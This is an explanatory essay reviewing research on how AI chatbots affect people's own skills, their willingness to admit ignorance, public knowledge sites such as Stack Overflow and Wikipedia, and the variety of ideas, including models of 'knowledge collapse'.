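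The study also measured accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, which is a better test of lasting skill. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done badly at the start of a session as well as at the end. The larger fall looks like deskilling, but it could also reflect tiredness, boredom or a short-lived habit of waiting for the chatbot's opinion. Rani and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI.

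In the study, people were no better at spotting fakes by themselves after repeated conversations with a chatbot that explained its evidence. Correcting their beliefs about particular photographs had not taught them how to examine new ones.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People often fail to notice how little they have learned. In an early study of ChatGPT and learning, Matthias Stadler asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen using either ChatGPT or Google. He told Refractor that the ChatGPT users found the task very easy but gave "surprisingly bad answers". Over the four weeks of Rani's study, 27% of participants became more convinced that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole did not improve.

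*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult a chatbot declined 6%. In a close replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

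Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions whose answers rarely appear in online text, and a chatbot model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In the three experiments that varied payment, unpaid participants gave the right answer 27.5% of the time without AI and only 9.2% of the time with it. Some people must therefore have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the chatbot's wrong one.

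Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI rated theirs at 30 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI rated their confidence at 76 but were right only 10% of the time.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When reminded of this rule before every question, people who could use AI consulted it less, raised their accuracy from 11% to 16% and declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. They evidently had some judgement they weren't otherwise using. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same rule. When the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, people still hardly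 ever declined.

Making the chatbot wrong let the researchers show that people will accept a fluent but worthless answer rather than admit they don't know. If the chatbot had usually been right, nobody could have said whether people who followed it were being careless or sensible.

But the design cannot show that trusting the chatbot was unreasonable. Participants had no way of knowing how bad it was on these questions, and most of them had probably seen chatbots answer simple factual questions correctly. Under the payment rule, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

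10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

which is more than nothing whenever p is above one half. Anyone who thought the chatbot was right more often than not was correct to answer instead of declining. The mistake was in the estimate of p, and the experiment gave people little help in correcting it.

The design also cannot show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest of the six questions, but were often right on the others. Someone who always copied a chatbot would outscore the unaided participants if it were right on more than 27.5% of the questions. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, a fall in "I don't know" answers would mostly mean that people knew more. The danger would be the 5% of answers that were wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether people who use a reliable chatbot can still recognise them.

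Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran experiments, described by Marcoccia and colleagues, that come closer to that test. They secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". However, they did not measure whether people declined to answer.

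### Brain activity and questionnaires

Three studies from 2025 often come up in discussions of AI and thinking, but none can show that AI weakens thinking. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions. We should expect roughly this if they were doing less of the writing, and it doesn't show that they had become less able to write. Only 18 people returned for a session in which the researchers switched the tools. According to Refractor, the researchers warned that the study was small and might not apply beyond essay writing, but some news coverage treated it as proof of damage to the brain.

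Michael Gerlich surveyed more than 600 people and found that the heaviest users of AI reported leaving the most mental work to tools and had the lowest critical-thinking scores. This may be because AI weakens critical thinking or because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Age, education and occupation could also affect both AI use and critical thinking.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on workers' reports of their own mental effort, which people judge poorly, and did not test their skills. Less effort on one task also need not mean weaker judgement, since a lawyer who spends less effort on a routine letter may be saving it for a difficult case. All three studies are useful for deciding what to test next, but they add little to the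 experiments that took the AI away and measured what people could still do.

### Calculators, search engines and Otto's notebook

People had the same fears about earlier tools. Teachers worried that calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic, but when Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies in 1986, they found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), when children are still learning the basics. In that grade, prolonged use seemed to hold back average pupils.

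The worries about search engines also had some basis. In 2011, psychologists found that people were less likely to remember facts they expected to be able to look up, a tendency that became known as the Google effect. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. This overconfidence therefore predates chatbots, though chatbots may make it worse by giving people a single finished answer.

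Supporters of AI in education can cite *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 69 experimental studies in which ChatGPT improved academic performance on average. Deng and colleagues also warned about how some of the studies tested students afterwards. If students can still use ChatGPT during a test, their scores reflect how well they perform with it rather than what they have learned. In Bastani's experiment, the same students would have looked successful if judged on their practice work but unsuccessful if judged on their exam.

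A deeper objection is that testing people without their tools may be the wrong test. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. By that reasoning, testing the voter without her chatbot is like testing Otto's memory without his notebook.

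Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, extend the argument to AI. They point out that people have always used tools for memory and calculation, and that this has usually reorganised mental work rather than weakened it. They see the risk in "unstructured delegation", where people also leave evaluation to AI and nothing prompts them to take any of it back.

The extended-mind argument is persuasive for skills that people no longer need. Few of us would benefit from learning to extract square roots by hand. The argument is weaker for judgement, because Otto had already accepted the things he wrote in his notebook. The voter's chatbot gives her claims she has never considered, and she needs some judgement of her own to decide whether to accept them. Otto also controls what is in his notebook, whereas a person who treats a chatbot as part of her mind lets a company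 change that part. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's behaviour for its users with a single update in April 2025.

Users therefore need to keep the skills that let them notice when the tool is wrong. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study lost most on debugging, which is one of those skills. A programmer may never have to write a particular kind of code unaided again, but someone has to recognise when the AI has written it badly.

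### Tools that leave some of the work to the user

The simplest remedy is to give hints before answers, as Bastani's tutor did. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) went further, testing a chatbot that asked questions and would not make decisions. The study involved 270 secondary-school pupils investigating how a community should respond to climate change. Those who used the chatbot improved their decision-making more than pupils who did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. Both groups improved more than pupils in ordinary lessons. Pupils who checked the AI's claims against their sources more often also improved more.

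This is encouraging but weak evidence. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to each method, so a few good teachers or keen classes could account for some of the difference. Keen pupils may also be more likely to check sources, so the checking may not have caused their gains.

Rani's study found a similar pattern. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better afterwards on their own. The researchers tested many conversational strategies on a small number of cases, so this could be a coincidence, but it fits what teachers know, that practice can teach more when it feels harder.

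Another common suggestion is to make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Research on automated advice suggests that deliberate obstacles like this can make people more critical of that advice. This may not be enough to teach them anything, though, since Rani's participants gave their own verdict before every conversation and still did not improve.

Schools and employers can also test people without AI from time to time. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce restrictions on AI. Two users can submit equally good programs there even if only one has learned to write them. Yao linked these users to international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with those contests selecting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding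 those who used it as a substitute for practice.

Developers have less reason to build tools that withhold answers. Most of Liu's participants asked for the answer when nothing stopped them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will tend to give people what they ask for. Gousopoulos could make sure his pupils used the chatbot that asked them questions because they used it only in supervised lessons. At home, a pupil who finds the questions tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer.

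## What happens to shared knowledge when fewer people work things out themselves?

A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer mostly harms her own education, but adults who stop working things out can also deprive other people, because investigating a question often produces something others can use. If a voter spent an evening studying the transport department's budget and posted her findings on the town's website, her neighbours could read, correct and add to them. If a chatbot explains the budget to her instead, she may understand it just as well, but the explanation stays in her account and the next person has to start again.

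A lot of shared knowledge exists only because people create it while pursuing their own ends. A programmer asks about a bug on Stack Overflow because she wants her program to work, and the answer then helps strangers for years. Economists would call her post a public good, because any number of people can use it without using it up and nobody has to pay. People usually produce too few public goods, since most of the benefit goes to others. If a chatbot fixes the bug privately, she no longer has a reason to post the question, although strangers still need the answer.

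### Acemoglu's model

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) turn this argument into a mathematical model. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of one person's situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares and bonds work, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People usually learn both kinds at once.

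In each period, everyone chooses how much effort to put into learning. In slightly simplified notation, the model has three central equations:

Y = s + a·e + τ

U = g·p(X) + c·p(X)·p(Y) − e^α/α

X′ = 1 / [1/(X + b·N·e) + D]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | A person's effort |
| Y | How precisely she knows her own situation |
| s | The precision she would have with no effort and no AI |
| τ | The precision that the AI's personal advice adds |
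| a, b | How much a unit of effort adds to her own knowledge (a) and to general knowledge (b) |
| X, X′ | The community's stock of general knowledge now (X) and in the next period (X′) |
| N | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| D | How fast the world changes, which makes old knowledge out of date |
| p(·) | The chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth |
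| g, c | The value of getting the general part right (g), and the extra value of getting both parts right (c) |
| U | Her overall benefit, after subtracting the cost of effort |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |

When she chooses how much effort to make, she considers only its effect on Y. She ignores her contribution to X because it is tiny and benefits people in later periods.

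Accurate AI advice reduces her effort because precision has diminishing returns. With a precision of 1, she has a 68% chance of judging her own situation well enough. Working to raise her precision to 4 increases that chance to 95%. But if the AI has already supplied those three extra units, the same work takes her only from 95% to 99%, and she will sensibly do less of it. More general knowledge, by contrast, increases her effort. Since p(X) multiplies p(Y), studying her own case benefits her less when the community knows little, so a loss of general knowledge discourages the effort that would replace it.

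### When does knowledge collapse?

Acemoglu and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" to mean that shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. Old books would still exist, but the world would have changed since they were written, and nobody would have kept up with the changes.

This can happen only if people cut their effort sharply when it brings them less. In the model, this response is the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. Collapse can become a trap only if ε is above 4. At ε = 4, people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if that reward halved.

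The number 4 is the value of ε at which two exponents are equal. When very little general knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X falls to a hundredth of an already low level, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to a millionth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

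When ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough. The more accurate the AI, the more knowledge the community needs to start with. If accuracy is above the threshold, every community ends up with none. When ε is below 4, communities don't get stuck with no general knowledge, but more accurate advice still leaves them with less of it.

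People's long-run welfare generally rises with the AI's accuracy at first and then falls. Better advice improves today's decisions, but each further improvement helps less, while the loss of general knowledge hurts more. The best level of accuracy is always below the collapse threshold. Welfare always rises when people pool what they learn more widely (a larger N), but the accuracy a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling it would require squaring N.

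Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve welfare by deliberately making AI advice less accurate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible. They also object to claims on social media that Acemoglu and colleagues' paper proves AI will destroy human knowledge, since whether knowledge collapses depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Professional standards and curiosity could keep people making an effort to learn even when AI gives good advice. Doctors, for example, still have to go to medical school even if a chatbot is good at diagnosis.

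### Peterson's model

In an earlier model, people keep contributing, but their contributions are too similar. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 simulated people may pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-generated sample from the middle, or do nothing. Their reward is how much their sample improves the accuracy of the public's picture of the curve. That picture combines the 100 most recent samples, good or bad, because Peterson assumes the public faces too many claims to evaluate each one.

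Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having. By this definition, a book that nobody thinks is worth opening counts as lost even if a library still has it. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price.

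People in this model can limit the loss of shared knowledge. When everyone neglects rare ideas, finding one becomes more valuable, so people who notice this look for them. The faster they learn which source is more valuable, the smaller the loss.

Both models depend heavily on a few assumptions:

| Model | Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People cut effort very sharply (ε above 4) | General knowledge falls, but there is no trap |
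| Acemoglu and colleagues | AI adds nothing to general knowledge | If AI adds some by itself, the stock never reaches zero |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People create general knowledge by working on their own problems | If it does not depend on that work, AI advice cannot reduce it |
| Peterson | AI omits everything beyond 0.75 standard deviations from the middle | With a cut-off of 2, the effect is minimal |
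| Peterson | Each generation takes the knowledge it inherits for the full range | Rare knowledge thins out, but the loss does not grow |

Peterson's cut-off is severe, since it excludes more than two-fifths of the curve. A chatbot that can search the web and find an obscure article on request is closer to the milder case. The effect also depends on whether people make such requests, and on how similar the chatbot's answers are when they don't.

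In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that Acemoglu's model has identical people in each generation and no overlap between generations. In real communities, older people who learned without AI work beside younger people who may not have. This overlap could slow a collapse, but it might only delay one if the older people retire without passing on what they know.

People can also check what they copy. Easy copying does not necessarily leave a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep up with a changing world. This result is called Rogers' paradox. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox persisted with AI but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

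### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers were among the first people whose work chatbots changed, and Stack Overflow has a public record of what they ask. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared the site with four others that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered advanced mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT handled badly. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

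Posts on Stack Overflow were already declining, from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. The weekly number then fell by another 20,000 in six months, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. The researchers allowed for each site's long-term trend, so the earlier decline can't easily explain the sudden one. But they can't rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow, such as its ban on AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT came out. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer, but these are simple before-and-after comparisons, so the earlier decline accounts for part of both drops.

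The public would have lost little if only routine questions had disappeared, since another question about how to write a loop adds almost nothing to the archive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received, which suggests that good posts disappeared along with poor ones. But their data cover only the first six months, and votes measure how useful readers found a post rather than how hard the question was.

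Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from 33.5% before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics that already had plenty of material on the site, where a chatbot would probably know the answer. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites two other studies that also found the remaining questions were harder.

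This is good evidence that routine questions declined first, but the percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If that total fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too, even though their share grew. Easy questions also bring beginners to the site, some of whom would later have answered harder questions.

Programmers still ask publicly about new tools. The share of questions tagged for OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150%. Part of the increase is because many more people were using the interface, but a chatbot trained before a tool existed also has little information about its faults.

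### Did people stop asking each other?

People seem to have kept asking one another for advice on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal or medical advice, with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. In the first six months, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The data are also consistent with a relative fall of up to 3.4%, but not a larger one.

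Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different types of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

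This is a serious concern for before-and-after comparisons, but less so for the Stack Overflow result, which used comparison sites over the same months. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's programming communities either, so subject matter can't fully explain the difference between Reddit and Stack Overflow. They suggest that people also visit such communities for recognition and shared experience. Stack Overflow offers less of that, so users who get their answers elsewhere have little reason to come back.

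Evidence on whether ChatGPT has reduced activity on Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared activity in 12 languages before and after ChatGPT's release. Page views fell significantly only in Swedish. Most languages had no significant change in the number of editors, though the number of edits fell in several. The study had no comparison group, so these changes could reflect news events or Wikipedia's long-term trends.

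*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares new articles that are similar to what ChatGPT produces with new articles that are not. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who co-wrote it, cite it in their paper on knowledge collapse as evidence that people read and write less where ChatGPT can replace Wikipedia. But among articles up to six months old, views and edits hardly changed for the similar ones and rose for the dissimilar ones. ChatGPT may have kept the similar articles from gaining views and edits too. Or many of the dissimilar articles may have covered recent events, which ChatGPT could not have known about and which attract readers and editors anyway.

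### Publishers and search summaries

Newspapers pay for reporting partly with advertising and subscriptions that depend on visits to their websites. If a search engine summarises an article so well that nobody opens it, the newspaper earns less from that reporting. Shared knowledge suffers later if the newspaper then stops sending a reporter to planning committee meetings.

A fall in a newspaper's traffic is weak evidence that AI summaries lead people to read fewer articles, because traffic also falls when an election ends or a social media site changes what it promotes. A better test would compare similar searches with and without a summary. Even then, someone who searches for the date of an election may never have intended to read an article.

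AI summaries don't always reduce activity on the sites they draw from. Zhang, Cui and Zhang, cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes. They detected no change in posts. Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit a few months before introducing the summaries, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Reddit also doesn't pay its contributors, so losing visits would not stop them from writing in the way it might stop a newspaper from paying a reporter.

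### More claims than people can check

AI can also harm shared knowledge by making contributions too easy to produce. The overloaded reviewers and officials whom Singh and Guzman Piedrahita describe then have more to read but no extra time to read it.

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, half of them sound, and its reviewers have 200 hours to read them. With two hours per paper, they accept every sound paper and catch 80% of the unsound ones, so the journal publishes 50 sound papers and 10 unsound ones. AI writing tools then double the number of submissions without changing the mix. With one hour per paper, the reviewers still accept every sound paper but catch only half of the unsound ones, so the journal publishes 100 sound papers and 50 unsound ones. Readers get twice as many sound papers, but the chance that any given paper will mislead them has doubled from one in six to one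 in three.

If AI helped reviewers check a paper in one hour as well as they used to in two, the proportion would return to one in six. But reviewers who all used the same tool would miss the same errors, like the 101 people who copied one adviser. Authors could also run the tool before submitting and fix only the faults it detects.

Public agencies have a partial remedy that journals lack. If 5,000 letters about the bus line make the same six arguments, officials can group them and consider each argument once. This works less well for factual claims. If 500 residents report 500 different hazards along the route, someone has to go and check each one, however well a chatbot wrote the reports.

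AI-written text had not overwhelmed human contributions on Reddit by 2025. Using AI-text detectors, Ibrahim and Zaki found that the share of AI-written posts had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, and they found no such difference in comments. Their method measures only the difference between the two kinds of community, so it would miss an increase that affected all of Reddit equally. The Reddit results are also weak evidence about journals or agencies, where a successful submission can advance a career or change a regulation.

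### Can AI and saved time make up the loss?

AI can produce general knowledge, especially when a computer can check the result. Acemoglu and colleagues mention programs that discovered new ways to multiply matrices and others that write mathematical proofs for software to verify. When they add such discoveries to their model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Answers to most questions about the world are harder to check. An AI can predict how many people will use a new bus line, but somebody has to build the line and count the passengers to check the prediction. Text that nobody has checked can degrade the models that later train on it.

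People might also use the time AI saves to investigate harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi argue that this would defeat Acemoglu's central mechanism if the new work added enough to shared knowledge. They cite studies in which AI helped customer-support workers and professional writers work faster, but those studies measured what the workers produced for their employers, not what they shared with the public.

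*Coding Alone?* comes closer to testing this on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss one another's work. As AI tools spread, how much people produced became less closely linked to how much they took part in public reviews and discussions. This is some evidence that extra output doesn't automatically bring extra sharing. Contact with new people and across projects fell less than other kinds of contact. Published code is also useful to others, so shared knowledge may have declined less than discussion did.

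Some of the missing knowledge may now sit in private chatbot conversations. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its first fix failed and its second worked, she records something useful, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only the company running the chatbot can learn from it. If the company trains a later model on such conversations, the next programmer with the same bug may get the working fix straight away. The company's users would then regain part of the public benefit, but they would have no public page where they could warn one another if the fix caused a different problem.

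## Does AI make people's information and ideas more alike?

A programmer with a bug and a voter with a question about the bus line may now both ask the same few chatbots. If those chatbots give everyone much the same answers, shared knowledge could narrow even if nobody stops writing for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow.

Researchers have measured how varied one model's answers are, how much different models' answers resemble one another, and how varied people's own work is after they use AI. Only the third measurement can show an effect on people, because people can ignore what a model suggests. If a chatbot suggested the same metaphor for time to every poet, it would not make the work of poets who ignored it more alike.

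### Seventy million claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 LLMs on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, based on real users' requests, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

The researchers compared claims rather than wording, because two essays on the Berlin Wall can contain the same information in different words. An LLM split every answer into single claims, about 70 million in total. A smaller model then checked whether similar claims implied each other. For example, "The Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989 the Wall came down" imply each other, so they would count as the same claim.

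To measure variety, the team borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is one claim's share of all the claims. Suppose a chatbot makes four different claims about the bus line. If it makes them equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, D falls to about 2.6, because users mostly hear the same thing. Rare claims turn up only in large samples, so the researchers also trimmed the samples to make the comparison fair.

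The baseline was up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic. These pages scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search. However, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, says that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied, and NDTV repeated the figure. The true gap is probably somewhat larger than measured, because the search sample was less complete than the others.

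Newer models generally did better than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. The study's senior author, Isabelle Augenstein, says that knowledge collapse, in Peterson's sense of a narrowing range of information, is not happening yet (Cawley, 2026, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*). Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement* adds that the mechanism for it already exists, since future models may learn from AI text that is less varied to begin with.

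Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat it more. Small models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because the formula counts invented claims too. A higher score is therefore a poor reason to choose a small model.

The study also compared the models' claims for eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles more for five countries and did not clearly reflect the local-language articles more for any. Someone who asks in English about a foreign politician is therefore likely to learn what English speakers have written about her and miss some of what people in her own country know.

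A weakness of the baseline is that hardly anyone reads 40 web pages. Suppose 60% of people open only Google's first result, 30% only the second and 10% only the third. By the same formula, together they read the equivalent of about two and a half pages. Wright's comparison shows how much variety a search makes available, but people who always click on the first link might lose little variety by switching to a chatbot.

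### Asking a second chatbot

Asking a second chatbot gives someone a wider range of ideas only if its answers differ from the first one's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means practically identical. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

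Any two sensible answers to the same request will have a good deal in common, so we should expect these numbers to be higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang's team found for answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

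In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. When Schaeffer's team had an LLM label 2,150 of the original project's answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The answers were even more concentrated on one idea than Jiang and colleagues had described, though there were many rare alternatives. When Schaeffer's team tried 12 subjects on newer models, the answers about time were also among the least varied.

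Neither team knows whether people's metaphors would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting metaphors from paid online participants, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that most of the participants had used an LLM.

A different count suggests that using a second chatbot adds some variety. Jiang's team pooled the answers of 25 models to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. Those 50 came from about 8 models, compared with one if every model had its own distinctive ideas and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. A public agency that buys from several AI providers to avoid uniform thinking will probably get some extra variety, but less than it might expect from the number of contracts.

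### Better stories, more alike

The best-known evidence about people's own work comes from an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in *Science Advances* in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people offered these ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers had scored low on a test of creativity. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote without AI.

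A writer offered help from AI has no reason to refuse it. Her story improves, and she can't see that it has become more like other people's because she reads only her own. A magazine editor would be pleased with any one of the stories but might struggle to fill an issue with them because they are too similar.

The experiment gave people set themes and ideas from a single model, so their writing was more likely to overlap than if they had written whatever they liked. Still, other work suggests that the effect extends beyond fiction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, one by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reporting that ChatGPT reduces the variety of ideas in brainstorming, and one by Matz, Horton and Goethals reporting that AI agents make people's choices less distinctive.

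The brainstorming result matters most for collective knowing, because a research group that thinks of fewer explanations will test fewer. None of these studies measured whether people's beliefs had become more alike, and a person can use a plot idea from a chatbot without changing what she believes.

### Has science narrowed?

Published papers record what scientists choose to study, so researchers can look for the same pattern over decades. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. It placed them on a kind of map, with similar papers close together, and compared the area covered by samples of AI-assisted papers and samples of other papers. The AI-assisted samples covered 4.63% less. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted study also cited one another 22% less often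 than papers that built on the same non-AI study.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. As with the stories, what helps individuals may harm the group. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which would draw scientists away from questions with little data.

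The study is weaker evidence about chatbots than it may appear. The papers it covers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in them is older technology, such as programs that classify images. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so a narrow range among them does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

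Research on the period since ChatGPT points in several directions:

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) | The variety of topics did not change in physics or mathematics after 2022, but fell in computer science and in health and life sciences |
| *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) | Scientists who draft papers with LLMs cite more varied earlier work, including books and little-cited papers |
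| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) | Research that adopts AI tends to be more novel, depending on how it adopts AI |

The two declines in topic variety have other likely explanations. Computer scientists have been moving towards deep learning and generative AI for years, and topic variety in their field fell at an almost constant rate. In health and life sciences, the decline became much steeper after 2022, but much of the similarity came from a common format that biomedical papers had adopted.

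The finding about citations and Hao's result could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. For example, if ten biologists ask a chatbot for further reading and it recommends the same five obscure books to all of them, each biologist's reference list becomes more varied, but the ten lists become more alike.

### One public or several?

Some researchers think AI could divide people rather than make them more alike. Yang and colleagues call this fragmentation. A chatbot that remembers users' politics, or adjusts its answers to how they phrase their questions, could give supporters of a bus line one set of facts and opponents another.

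Suppose that 12 claims about the bus line used to reach everyone in town, and that each voter now hears only four:

| | Claims each voter hears | Claims heard in the town as a whole | Claims both sides hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Homogenization | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fragmentation | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Each voter is equally badly informed in both cases. If AI has given everyone the same facts, supporters and opponents can still argue about them, but eight claims, perhaps including the running costs, have disappeared from the debate. If AI has given each side different facts, more information survives, and a reporter who talked to both sides could recover it. But the two sides no longer have any facts in common, and each may think the other is making things up.

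Wright's study could not have detected this kind of division because the models had no information about who was asking. A divided town would score higher on total variety than a uniform one, so total variety alone is a poor measure of how healthy a debate is.

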